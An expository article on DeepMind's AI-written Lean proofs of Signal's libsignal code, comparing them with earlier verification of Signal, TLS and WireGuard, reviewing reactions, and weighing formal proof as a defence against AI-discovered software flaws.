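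Later researchers relied more on automatic tools, such as ProVerif and Tamarin for the symbolic model and CryptoVerif for the computational one. When Signal introduced PQXDH, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues examined it with ProVerif and CryptoVerif in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (2023). They found no serious problem in the design, but some imprecisions and pitfalls in the specification.

One pitfall was that Bob's phone signs both an elliptic-curve prekey and a post-quantum prekey with the same identity key, but the first specification didn't require the signed bytes to show which kind of key they contained. A dishonest server could have sent Alice's phone the elliptic-curve prekey in place of the post-quantum one. The signature would have been valid, but nothing guarantees that a secret encapsulated for the wrong kind of key stays secret. Signal's own software was safe because its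 two kinds of key have different lengths, but another program that followed the same specification might not have been.

The other main weakness required a thief who had one of Bob's post-quantum private keys:

1. The server gives Alice's phone the prekey that matches the stolen private key.
2. Alice's phone encapsulates SS for that prekey, and the thief recovers SS.
3. The thief encapsulates the same SS for a different prekey of Bob's, whose private key is still safe, and sends Bob the new ciphertext.
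4. Both phones derive the same session key. Bob's phone has used a safe prekey, but the thief knows SS.

The thief still lacks the Diffie-Hellman results, but could later compute them with a quantum computer. The attack works only if whoever encapsulates the secret can choose it freely. Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM, mixes the public key into the secret, so Signal was safe from this attack too.

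Rolfe Schmidt of Signal was one of the four people who did the analysis, and together they improved the specification. It now requires the two kinds of key to have different encodings and deals with key encapsulation mechanisms that lack Kyber's protection.

In 2023 Cas Cremers, Charlie Jacomme and Aurora Naska showed that someone who had copied a phone's keys could sometimes keep access to a Signal conversation even after the Double Ratchet had recovered. The cause was Sesame, the layer that lets one conversation use several sessions. Said and colleagues found the same weakness in their 2026 models of Signal and WhatsApp Web.

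Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) then found three attacks that weakened or broke the Double Ratchet's forward secrecy. They believe these were the first known attacks of that kind. They confirmed two in Signal's main implementation, and the third was in the specification. Signal's developers fixed all three.

Researchers have also used Tamarin to prove the security of PQ3, the protocol behind Apple's iMessage. The summary quoted by OSnews describes a detailed model of the protocol that covers recovery from theft, even against quantum attackers. None of this work conflicts with DeepMind's claims, because it proves theorems about models rather than programs.

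### Programs written to be verified

The simplest way to get a proof about a program is to write a new one in a language designed for proofs. In 2019 Jonathan Protzenko and colleagues did this for Signal, writing LibSignal* (Signal* for short) in F*, which lets programmers write proofs alongside their code. They proved that the program follows a specification of the protocol and has no memory errors, then compiled it to run in web browsers.

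In 2021 another group used F* to prove forward secrecy and post-compromise security for an executable implementation of Signal. The proof was in the symbolic model and covered conversations of any length. It connected the protocol's security to code five years before DeepMind did, but hardly anyone sends messages with that code.

TLS has a longer history of verification. In 2013, the developers of miTLS published a security proof for their own TLS program, which could communicate with ordinary browsers and servers. Slides from the OpenSSL Conference list many verified TLS components. According to the slides, each took "many PhD student-years", and researchers spent 90% of that time proving that C or assembly code uses memory safely. Successful projects avoided much of this work by writing in a language designed for proofs and generating the C code from it. The slides also present BERT13,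 a newer verified TLS program written in Rust, an already widely used language.

DeepMind's agents had to take libsignal's code as it was, which is why the word "unmodified" matters in the paper's claim.

### Code that people already used

Signal had verified some of its code before DeepMind's proof. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, worked with Signal on SPQR from the start of the design through to the code. They used the tool hax to translate SPQR's Rust code into F*, where they proved that no input can make the code stop with an error and that some central functions return the right results.

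For example, SPQR's erasure code uses an arithmetic with its own rules for adding and multiplying. A fast function for this arithmetic can be hard to read, so the proof shows that it always agrees with a slow, simple definition. Signal's developers rerun the checks whenever the code changes, so these proofs, unlike DeepMind's so far, stay up to date.

Signal's earlier proofs cover only part of its code and include no theorem about an attacker. DeepMind's proof is also partial, since it omits group chats and the cryptographic primitives. The lack of a theorem about an attacker therefore distinguishes the earlier proofs from DeepMind's better than their incompleteness does.

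The same distinction applies to s2n, the TLS library that Amazon uses for many of its services. In 2018 researchers reported proofs that parts of s2n, including the code that controls the order of steps in a TLS handshake, match their specifications. Amazon reran these proofs after every change. The proofs would fail if the code skipped a step, but they don't show that the handshake keeps its keys secret.

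A proof about HMAC comes closer to DeepMind's result in one respect. In 2015 Lennart Beringer and colleagues proved that an implementation of HMAC from OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, follows the standard. They also proved that the standard's definition of HMAC has the expected security in the computational model, and connected both proofs to the output of a verified compiler. But HMAC is a primitive, and a protocol has many more ways to fail. Apple has also published proofs that its production code for two post-quantum algorithms, which are primitives too, follows the official standards.

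WireGuard is harder to reconcile with DeepMind's claim to be first. In 2023, Linard Arquint and colleagues verified a substantial part of its official Go implementation. They started with a Tamarin model whose security they had proved. From it, they generated rules for what each side may send and receive, then proved that the Go code obeys them. By a general theorem, the security properties they had proved for the model also hold for the code.

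The earlier work connects protocol-level security to a widely used implementation, but the researchers seem to have simplified the code before verifying it, and they didn't cover all of it. DeepMind's claim to be first still holds, mainly because it includes the word "unmodified".

### Proofs about compiled programs

DeepMind was not the first to prove the security of a protocol from its machine code either. CryptoBap, the framework in Nasrabadi's thesis, does this for ARM and RISC-V processors. It translates the instructions into a simpler language, then follows every path through the program, using symbols in place of actual keys and messages. For example, if the program calls a function to encrypt a message m with a key k and then sends the result, CryptoBap records that the program sends enc(m, k), without analysing the encryption function itself.

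The result is a model of everything the program can send and receive. CryptoBap passes this model to ProVerif or CryptoVerif, which try to prove that the program keeps its secrets and authenticates the other side. In 2023 Nasrabadi and two colleagues reported using CryptoBap on TinySSH, a small program for logging in to remote computers, and on WireGuard.

The WireGuard result is the most serious challenge to the paper's claim. It covers machine code and security against an attacker, and the protocol is widely used. If the researchers analysed the unmodified code that WireGuard's users run, the claim is wrong as stated.

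DeepMind's result would still go further. CryptoBap can only follow loops that run a limited number of times, whereas a Signal conversation can go on indefinitely. CryptoBap's proofs also pass through several separate programs, and a mistake in any of them could make the result wrong. DeepMind seems to have kept the whole argument in Lean.

Zellic's October 2026 work concerns a different problem. Leip presents it as the first published machine-checked proof about an entire run of a Linux program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, on an x86 processor. The proof covers everything from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits, including the library's complicated setup. Before a simple program's own code begins, glibc on x86 typically runs about ten times as many different instructions as a smaller library does on RISC-V.

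The theorem assumes that the processor is the same model as in Zellic's test machine, that Linux provides the memory the program requests, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem isn't about a cryptographic protocol, so it doesn't compete with DeepMind's proof. Zellic began the project in mid-September, using advanced AI models guided by experts, so DeepMind was not alone in using AI to prove theorems about compiled programs in 2026.

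### Signal Shot

Signal had already joined Signal Shot, a public effort to verify Signal's protocol and code in Lean. Its partners in the project are the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. The partners announced the project at a workshop in Paris. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) gives the date as 20 April 2026, while de Moura's *Lean* (2026) gives it as 21 April.

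De Moura's slides describe Signal Shot's goal as verifying the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation, while Cryspen's post also includes the Signal app, which would be a much larger task. Before the launch, de Moura compared Signal Shot to the Liquid Tensor Experiment in *Why Lean?* (2026). In that experiment, volunteers used Lean to check a difficult theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, which persuaded many mathematicians that Lean could handle current research.

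Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, divides the work into stages. DeepMind's proof covers some of the same ground by another route:

| Stage | Task | How much of it DeepMind's proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Define the protocols and attackers, and prove the protocols secure | PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet, but not SPQR's post-quantum recovery |
| 1B | Translate Signal's Rust functions into Lean and prove them correct | The machine code of the verified program, except the primitives |
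| 2 | Connect the protocols to the functions | Yes, for one-to-one messages |
| 3A | Verify the management of sessions | Not for people with several devices |
| 3B | Combine the proofs about separate protocols | The handshake together with the Triple Ratchet |

Stage 1B relies on Aeneas, which turns Rust functions into Lean functions that a person can read. Suppose a Rust function adds 1 to the number of messages that Alice has sent:

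```
Rust:  fn sent(count: &mut u32) { *count += 1; }

Lean:  def sent (count : U32) : Result U32 := count + 1#u32
```

The Rust function changes a number stored in memory. The Lean function has no memory to change, so it takes the old number and returns the new one. This translation is faithful because the marker `&mut` guarantees that no other part of the program can read or change the number while the function is using it. `Result` means the function returns either a number or an error, since the sum may not fit in 32 bits. One can then prove that `sent` returns the old number plus 1 whenever the old number is below 2^32 − 1.

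A proof about the Lean function doesn't involve memory addresses, but it depends on Aeneas and the Rust compiler being correct. Aeneas also can't translate every Rust program. Tegmark's plan begins with "shovel-ready" functions, presumably those Aeneas can already translate.

In Signal Shot, much as in DeepMind's project, people write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. According to Tegmark's slides, people are also supposed to check that Signal Shot's proofs are readable and easy to maintain, which nobody could do for DeepMind's 6.5 million lines. Signal Shot's proofs should therefore be easier for programmers to repair when Signal's code changes, though they will probably take longer to finish.

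In April most of the work remained to be done. Tegmark showed maps of the functions in libsignal and SPQR and asked the audience to help write specifications and proofs for them. The examples included short functions that read parts of a user's address. Cryspen and Runtime Verification, the verification company that wrote *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, intended to contribute. The list of collaborators also included Samuel Schlesinger of Google, apparently the same person as Sam Schlesinger, a co-author of DeepMind's paper.

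Press coverage of DeepMind's announcement includes no reply from Signal Shot's leaders and no mention of a change to their plans. They still have good reasons to continue, since their proof would still hold if the compiler changed and stage 3A could address the weakness in how Signal manages sessions.

A second proof would also help check DeepMind's specifications. If Signal Shot's researchers define forward secrecy without copying DeepMind's definition, they can compare the two. Any difference would mean that at least one team had made a mistake or chosen a weaker property. The comparison would be less useful if the same people wrote both definitions.

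### Which claim survives

These are the earlier results closest to DeepMind's:

| Earlier work | What it proves | How it differs from DeepMind's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Signal programs in F* (2019 and 2021) | The code is correct, or has the protocol's security properties | Researchers wrote the programs for verification |
| Amazon's s2n (2018) | Parts of a widely used TLS library match their specifications | It has no theorem about the security of the handshake |
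| Signal's checks of SPQR (2025) | The code doesn't stop with an error, and some functions are correct | It has no theorem about an attacker |
| WireGuard in Go (2023) | Much of the official program has the protocol's security properties | The researchers seem to have simplified the code |
| CryptoBap on WireGuard (2023) | Machine code keeps secrets and authenticates the other side | It can't follow loops of unlimited length |

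The work on s2n and WireGuard refutes the broadest version of the claim, that nobody had formally verified the implementation of any widely deployed cryptographic protocol, unless "verified" has a very narrow meaning. The blog's version, which includes the words "like Signal", is defensible if it refers only to messaging protocols and to proofs of security, but most readers would not guess both restrictions.

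The paper's claim is much better, but CryptoBap leaves some doubt about it. It would be safer to say that these are the first proofs to connect Signal's main security properties to the unmodified code of libsignal. None of the earlier work contradicts that, and it is still a considerable achievement.

DeepMind's researchers also relied on earlier work on Signal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the project built partly on earlier verification done without AI, but doesn't name that work. Cryptographers had also already defined which message keys should stay secret after a theft, and DeepMind's team needed such definitions before its agents could prove anything.

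Earlier researchers had also removed flaws that could have made the theorems false. If the forward-secrecy flaws that Cheval and colleagues found had remained in libsignal and affected the code DeepMind verified, no agent could have proved that the code had forward secrecy.

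## The release of the proofs and the reaction of Signal and cryptographers

DeepMind's researchers built on other people's published work and have published their own Lean code so that outsiders can check it. A computer can do most of the checking, but experts have to judge the specifications, and the first reactions came too soon for anyone to have done that thoroughly.

### What DeepMind released

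The code is in DeepMind's public GitHub repository, code-verification. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* describes the specifications and proofs as open source but doesn't name the licence. WIRED, as quoted by Schneier, reports that the researchers released the proofs and specifications to help other verification work.

Besides the specifications and proofs, a complete release has to include the definitions of ARM instructions, because Lean couldn't check the proofs without them, and the compiled program in some form, because the theorems are about particular bytes. Chaudhuri and colleagues also put their paper online as a set of web pages, with appendices on the Signal protocol and both kinds of security proof that should help readers follow the definitions.

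The specifications could be useful even to people who never write a proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that programmers can test software against a formal model if a computer can run the model. For example, Signal's programmers could send the same thousand messages, some late and some forged, to a new version of libsignal and to a model of the protocol, then look for differences in how the two respond.

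None of these descriptions of the release mentions the software that runs the agents. Google has released Gemini Carbon, the model behind them, but anyone repeating the project would apparently have to build their own team of agents around it. That makes it harder to assess the claim in the paper's abstract that AI can make formal verification practical for real-world systems, because a finished proof doesn't show how much computing or help the agents needed.

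### Running the kernels

To check the proof from its source code, a person first has to build it by having Lean run the commands in all 6.5 million lines. This is the slow part, because commands such as `omega` have to search for an argument. A kernel then only has to check the arguments they found.

The kernel's part can be surprisingly quick. De Moura reports that con-leche, the kernel with a proof of its own consistency, checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. Building Mathlib from source takes hours on an ordinary computer. With Lean 4.35 or later, one command checks a finished development with the official kernel and four others:

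```
lake check --paranoid
```

Neither the paper's abstract nor the press coverage gives the time or hardware needed for the Signal proof. The best available comparison is Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is twice as long. Kevin Buzzard built that proof on a borrowed machine, which would probably be enough for the Signal proof too. But length is an unreliable guide, since one very large step can need more memory than thousands of small ones.

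### Listing the axioms

Checking which axioms a theorem depends on takes one line. For the theorem about the midpoint program, the command and a typical answer are:

```
#print axioms mid_correct

'mid_correct' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are the three axioms of ordinary mathematics in Lean. If the list included `sorryAx`, the proof would be unfinished.

An outsider should also look for axioms that record the result of a calculation. Some Lean commands save time by running a calculation as a compiled program and adding the answer as an axiom, so the kernel never checks the calculation. An agent proving facts about processor instructions has to do a lot of arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, so it might use this shortcut. A proof that used it could still be correct, but readers would have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

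### Matching the file to Signal's code

The kernels and the list of axioms can confirm that some ARM program has the stated properties. To confirm that the program contains Signal's code, an outsider has to compile it again:

1. Download libsignal 0.105.4 and the matching version of spqr from Signal, instead of using copies supplied by DeepMind.
2. Compile them with the harness, using the same version of the Rust compiler and the same settings.
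3. Compare the resulting file, byte by byte, with the bytes that the theorems are about.

If the files are identical, the claim that the researchers left libsignal unmodified is correct. If they differ, the cause may be harmless, because Rust programs often contain the names of the folders they were compiled in, for use in error messages. The same source code can therefore produce different files on two computers. The outsider would then have to check whether any instructions differ too. If they do, the theorems would still be true, but they would apply to a program that nobody else has.

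### Independent checks so far

The anoni.net community had found no reproduction by other researchers as of 14 November 2026, four days after the release. That is too soon to draw conclusions from the absence, and someone may have run the kernels successfully without announcing it.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released ten days after DeepMind's, drew attention much faster. Breitner recalls that people rushed to check it with con-leche. They had little to read because Mathlib already contained the statement. Someone who ran the same kernels on the Signal proof would still have to read 26,000 lines of definitions to know what the result meant.

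To fully replicate DeepMind's work, another team would have to write its own specifications and have its own agents prove them. Signal Shot could eventually do something close to that.

### Signal's response

Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. Kret co-wrote the specification of the PQXDH handshake, so he is well placed to judge whether DeepMind's theorems describe what it is supposed to do.

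But Kret isn't an independent reviewer. Kret's statement appeared in Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement, and Schock reports that Signal employees had given feedback on the method. Signal also benefits from good news about its code. The statement is evidence that Signal takes the result seriously, but weaker evidence that anyone there has checked all the definitions.

### Reactions from outside

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime security writer, welcomed the news on 17 November, writing "This seems like a good thing". The rest of his post is quotations from WIRED and DeepMind. He gives no reasons for his view and doesn't claim to have examined the proof.

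WIRED called the proof "a landmark development" and further "independent validation" of the cryptography. Google is independent of Signal, but Google Messages uses the Signal protocol, so the company has an interest in the result. Ars Technica republished WIRED's report, so its article isn't a second assessment. The report's best-known caution, about the cost of computing and the difficulty of scaling up, came from Google and Chaudhuri.

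Jonathan Katz, a prominent cryptographer, co-wrote the paper. He also co-wrote a standard textbook that teaches the kind of definitions the computational theorems rely on. His involvement is a good reason to expect competent specifications. But an author can easily miss a difference between what the team meant and what it wrote in a definition, so outside reviewers are still needed.

A reader of Schneier's blog, writing as Rontea, expects the real challenge to be verifying whole applications, and thinks that banks, governments and the defence industry will watch the cost. Chaudhuri would presumably agree. Another reader, dsanford0, wants much more verification now that AI-written code may contain hidden instructions, and thinks it should be easy because many programs are simple finite-state machines. Such a program has a limited number of possible states, and a computer can sometimes check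 them all. That wouldn't work for Signal's code, because a single 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values and a conversation can go through any number of keys.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the announcement received 610 points and 182 comments within about 18 hours, according to Ganglani. These numbers don't measure expert approval. Ganglani writes that the sharpest commenters objected that the marketing implies the proof covers more than it does, but doesn't name them.

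Ganglani also complains that almost no early coverage stated this gap plainly. That is unfair to VPNLab, whose article on the day of the announcement listed group chats, the mobile apps and key generation among the things left out.

People had a similar argument in September, when Boris Cherny of Anthropic described using Claude and Lean to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus recall that some people concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others thought everyone involved was pretending. They call the backlash "half right". The criticism of the Signal proof could also be called half right, because the proof is a real achievement but covers less than some headlines suggest.

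### The objection that nobody can read it

Clive Robinson asked on Schneier's blog who would read the whole proof, and the answer is probably nobody. AI Founders' *Agenti DeepMindu napsali 6,5 milionu řádků důkazů pro Signal* (2026), from a Czech website, accepts this and argues that people can trust an agent's output only if a checker outside the agent's control verifies it.

Lean's kernel can do this because it doesn't have to understand the whole argument. It checks one small step at a time. In the proof about the midpoint program, for example, one step combines these two facts:

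```
mod_small : x < y → x % y = x
small     : a + b < 2^64
```

The first is the theorem about remainders from Lean's library. The kernel substitutes *a* + *b* for *x* and 2^64 for *y*. The condition becomes *a* + *b* < 2^64, which is what `small` states, so the kernel accepts the conclusion that (*a* + *b*) % 2^64 = *a* + *b*. If the agent had instead supplied a proof of *a* + *b* < 2^65, the kernel would have rejected the step because the proof didn't match the condition.

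Once the kernel has checked a step, later steps can use its conclusion without repeating the argument for it. A longer proof takes the kernel more time, but it checks every step by the same rules. Human readers, however, get tired and lose track. A reader who judged 99.9% of the 6.5 million lines correctly would still misjudge 6,500 of them, so even a careful reading of the whole proof would add little to what the kernel has already established.

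Robinson also worried that language models have trouble with things that weren't in their training data. That could make an agent fail more often on Signal's code than on familiar mathematics, but the kernel wouldn't accept a failed proof. The worry is more serious for the specifications, which an AI model helped to write.

Experience with AI-written mathematics so far only weakly supports either side. Xena reports that OpenAI retracted three of the 722 papers it released in October because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. But about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time. If the three papers shared the same error, they also weren't independent cases.

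A proof that nobody understands still has drawbacks. Mathematicians read proofs partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, and a programmer at Signal might want to know why a certain check is necessary before changing it. The programmer can't learn that from the fact that Lean's kernel accepted the proof. This matters much less to a user who only wants to know whether the verified code has the stated properties.

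### The part that people do have to read

In its headline, AI Founders credits people with writing the 26,000 lines and calls the lines the real product. "The real product" is a fair description, but the credit isn't quite right, because an agent helped write the lines. People therefore have to check them as they would a colleague's work, without assuming that an expert chose every word.

Reading them is feasible but slow. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. That is longer than the four weeks five people spent on the proof, according to the anoni.net community. Some definitions would take a few seconds to read, but a definition of which keys the attacker may steal could take a day.

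Few people could do the whole review alone, because it requires reading Lean fluently, knowing how cryptographers define an attacker's success, and understanding ARM instructions well enough to notice a wrong one. A team could divide the work, with cryptographers checking the definitions of security and processor specialists checking the definitions of machine code. Somebody would still have to check where the two parts meet, such as the definition of which bytes in memory represent a session key.

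Reviewers can test the definitions in Lean as well as read them. If they suspect that the definitions don't let the attacker resend an old message, they can try to prove that there is a run in which the attacker does so. They could ask an AI agent to write the proof, since the kernel would check it and the statement would be short enough to read. A successful proof would show that the definitions allow resending, and a failed attempt would show reviewers which definition to examine more closely.

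## Proof as a defence against flaws that AI finds

Reading 26,000 lines of definitions is a lot of work for a proof that turned up no new flaws in Signal. DeepMind's researchers think such work is worthwhile because AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. They and other people at Google have made the case in several places, and it comes to this:

1. AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.
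2. A proof rules out every flaw that would break the stated property, including flaws nobody has found yet.
3. AI makes such proofs affordable.
4. Developers should therefore prove critical software correct, and not only patch it.

DeepMind cited the worry about speed before the Signal proof, in 2025, to explain why it had built CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code, according to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind’s New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) goes further and calls manual patching "no longer sustainable". Anthropic likewise considers the standard defences insufficient and wants ways to prove that code has no bugs. All these companies sell AI that could do this work, which is a reason to check each claim separately.

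### Are people falling behind?

AI makes flaws easier to find. Google warns of AI-driven attacks that can identify thousands of vulnerabilities in minutes, and Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. Neither statement shows how quickly people fix flaws. Measuring that would require comparing the number of flaws people report with the number they fix over the same period.

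Repairs will probably still fall behind the discovery of flaws. An AI model can search many programs at once, but the people who maintain each program have to confirm every reported flaw, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. If the number of reports doubles and the number of maintainers doesn't, reports will pile up.

The flaws that AI finds may also be worse than average. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that they are more likely to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer. This could partly reflect what people ask AI to look for. There is good evidence that AI finds flaws quickly. It is reasonable to expect that repairs are falling behind, but this has not been firmly established.

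### Why not let AI do the patching?

If people can't fix flaws fast enough, AI could fix them instead, and no proof would be necessary. Google's attempt at this is CodeMender, which DeepMind announced in October 2025, a year before the Signal proof, although Ganglani places both in the same week. According to The Hacker News (2025), CodeMender repairs new flaws as soon as someone spots them and rewrites existing code to remove whole classes of flaws.

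TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* reports that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers reviewed its patches. At that rate, fixing 1,000 flaws would take about seven years. Today's version may be much faster than the 2025 one, but human review would still limit how many patches it could deliver.

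Google has since turned CodeMender into a product. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, describes how it uses a sandbox that the customer controls to test whether a flaw is exploitable. This helps customers decide what to fix first. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* promises to "eliminate manual verification and patching". Customers may want to keep some control, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*, reports that Google added restrictions on its security agents five days before DeepMind announced the Signal proof.

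Even good patches don't show how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its developers have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, which leaves five on average. An attacker whose search is equally good but independent of the developers' has a 99% chance of finding at least one remaining flaw. If only the developers' search improves, to 99.9%, the attacker's chance falls to about 9%.

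If both sides use the same AI model, however, the attacker's search may miss the same five flaws, and patching would be enough until a better model came out. The need for proof therefore depends on how thorough the developers' search is and whether attackers will later have something better. Leip, whose employer works on verification, similarly asks for stronger evidence than a search that found no bugs.

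Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) reports that DeepMind's announcement proposes pairing formal verification with tools such as CodeMender, in response to attackers who use AI. The pairing is still a plan, listed among the next steps with a warning that scaling up will take more research.

One sensible way to combine CodeMender with formal proof would be to have CodeMender patch the code, other agents repair the proof, and Lean's kernel check that the new version still has every proved property. A person reviewing the patch then wouldn't need to check whether it had broken any of those properties, but would still have to check everything the specification didn't cover, such as whether a feature had stopped working.

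### Which flaws a proof excludes

The claim that a proof rules out every flaw that would break the stated property is true almost by definition, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. How much protection that gives depends on the property. DeepMind's researchers proved that libsignal keeps keys and messages secure. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic and Theorem had announced proofs of something simpler, that programs built from 123 open-source libraries don't crash. The two kinds of proof exclude quite different flaws:

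| Flaw | Does the Signal proof exclude it? | Does a no-crash proof exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program uses a prekey without checking its signature | Yes | No |
| A memory error overwrites a key | Yes, if this would break a proved security property | Yes |
| A malformed message crashes the program | No | Yes |
| The compiler introduces a mistake | Yes, if this would break a proved security property | Yes, if this would cause a crash |
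| The program returns a wrong answer and carries on | Only if this would break a proved security property | No |
| The time a calculation takes reveals part of a key | No | No |
| The specification omits something important | No | No |
| A user gives a password to an impostor | No | No |

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its answers are correct. The midpoint program returns a wrong answer when its inputs are too large, but it doesn't crash, so someone could prove it crash-free without noticing the bug.

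Many of the flaws recorded each year are in web applications. For example, an online shop might show one customer another customer's orders. This can happen even if the shop's software doesn't crash and its encryption is perfect. A proof could rule out this flaw only if someone had first written down who is allowed to see which orders. The share of recorded flaws that proofs could realistically have prevented is therefore unknown, and it may be small.

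Other checks can cover some of what a proof leaves out. Philipp couldn't prove that the AI-written cryptographic code avoided timing leaks, so two tools tested parts of the code for such leaks, and the agent had to keep working until the code passed. These tests can miss leaks, but they would catch some flaws that neither kind of proof in the table rules out.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

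The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. For each library, someone had already written one or more small test programs that take any sequence of bytes and pass it to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, which changes the claim like this:

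```
Fuzz test:  on every input tried so far, the program did not crash
Theorem:    on every input under 64 MB, the program does not crash
```

There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs under 64 megabytes, so no fuzzer could try them all. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that "crash" includes memory errors and failures of assertions, which are checks that programmers write to stop a program when something is wrong. The 239 entry points are the test programs, about two per library. The theorems don't cover functions that no test calls, directly or indirectly, and a larger input could still cause a crash.

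Using existing tests avoided much of the difficulty with specifications. People had already written the tests for another purpose, so Claude had no chance to make them easier to prove. What counts as a crash is also much less open to argument than what counts as forward secrecy.

Trying to write the proofs revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write outside the memory set aside for them. A fuzzer finds such a bug only if it generates an input that triggers it. A proof must cover every input, so it fails at the faulty step, as the proof about the midpoint program did.

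These bugs also show why proof can't replace patching. Nobody can prove that a program never crashes until someone fixes the bugs that crash it. The proof then applies to the repaired version, which protects nobody until the maintainers accept the repair and users install it. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, several hundred more will add to the queue, although reports that come with a fix should take less time.

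The theorems concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors with a small version of the standard C library. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with the larger glibc. The proofs don't directly cover those versions, but the repairs help them because all the versions share the repaired source code. For most users, the repairs are probably more useful at present than the proofs.

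### Are such proofs affordable?

Smith says formal verification has been too expensive for almost everyone. Proofs for 123 libraries are good evidence that this has changed for simple properties, at least for a company with its own AI model. A volunteer who maintains one library may not be able to pay for the computing or judge whether the resulting theorem is useful.

Philipp gives one of the few direct comparisons between a developer's work and an agent's. A junior developer needed about six weeks to write and verify FrodoKEM, while supervising an agent on a comparable version took about six hours. Six weeks is about 240 working hours, so the agent reduced the human work by a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting review and preparing the agent's instructions. But this is a single case, and the proofs for both versions showed only that the code was free of run-time errors.

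There is good evidence that AI makes it affordable to prove code free of crashes and memory errors. For properties as complicated as post-compromise security, the claim is still mostly a forecast, because Signal's is the only finished proof of this kind and DeepMind hasn't disclosed its cost.

### Programs without a specification

Few programs have anything like Signal's published protocol documents, and a proof is useless, however easy it is to produce, if nobody can agree on what to prove. Supporters of verification reply that developers can reuse specifications. Almost any program can reasonably be required not to crash, and published standards can supply stronger requirements. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the document that defines the compression format.

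Parts of DeepMind's work could also be reused, including its definitions of ARM instructions. Meta could probably adapt many of the definitions about the Signal protocol to prove things about its own app, WhatsApp. Leip expects a proof checker and a processor model, once built, to serve many proofs, so that the remaining work is to write the statements about each program.

Proof is harder to use as a defence when nobody has stated precisely what the software should do. An online shop's rules about refunds and discounts are specific to that shop, and its managers may change them every month. They would have to state the rules precisely before anyone could prove that the software followed them, and for most shops that would cost more than a few mistaken refunds.

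### Attackers can go around the proof

An attacker who can't break libsignal can instead attack the phone's operating system or trick the phone's owner. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post, complains that people talk about strong links and ignore the rest of the chain, and suggests that one strong link can do more harm than all the weak ones. That could happen if people trusted Signal with secrets they would otherwise keep off their phones.

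But attacking something the proof doesn't cover can be much more expensive. A flaw in how libsignal checks keys might let whoever controls the server read many people's conversations at once, while someone who attacks phones has to break into a phone at one end of each conversation. So removing such a flaw is worthwhile even if every phone has other weaknesses, although it does little for someone a well-funded attacker has singled out.

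Developers can also verify the parts of a system that limit the damage when another part fails. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* gives memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries as examples of critical components that formal verification can prove correct. Memory isolation stops one program from reading or changing another's data. If it works, an attacker who takes over a phone's weather app still can't copy Signal's keys. The proofs about the seL4 kernel are valuable because they protect each program from flaws in the others.

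Galois, which sells formal verification, gives the example of an attempted intrusion into the water system of the Monterrey area in Mexico, in which the attackers used Claude and GPT models. The example shows that attackers use AI against important targets, but a proof might not have helped, because intruders often get in with stolen passwords or through badly configured equipment.

### Starting with small, critical components

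The usual answer to the problem of cost is to begin where a failure would do the most harm and the code is short. Newzroom dot Africa mentions the software in medical devices and power grids. An insulin pump is a good candidate because one of its most important safety properties fits on a line:

```
In every run, the pump delivers at most L units of insulin in any hour.
```

A doctor sets the limit L. The code that enforces it could be a tiny part of the pump's software, and it probably changes much less often than libsignal, so the proof would stay valid for longer. The proof would have to assume that the motor delivers the amount the software requests, which engineers can test separately, and that the doctor entered the right limit. A pump that never delivered any insulin would also satisfy the property, so the developers would need a second theorem about the minimum dose.
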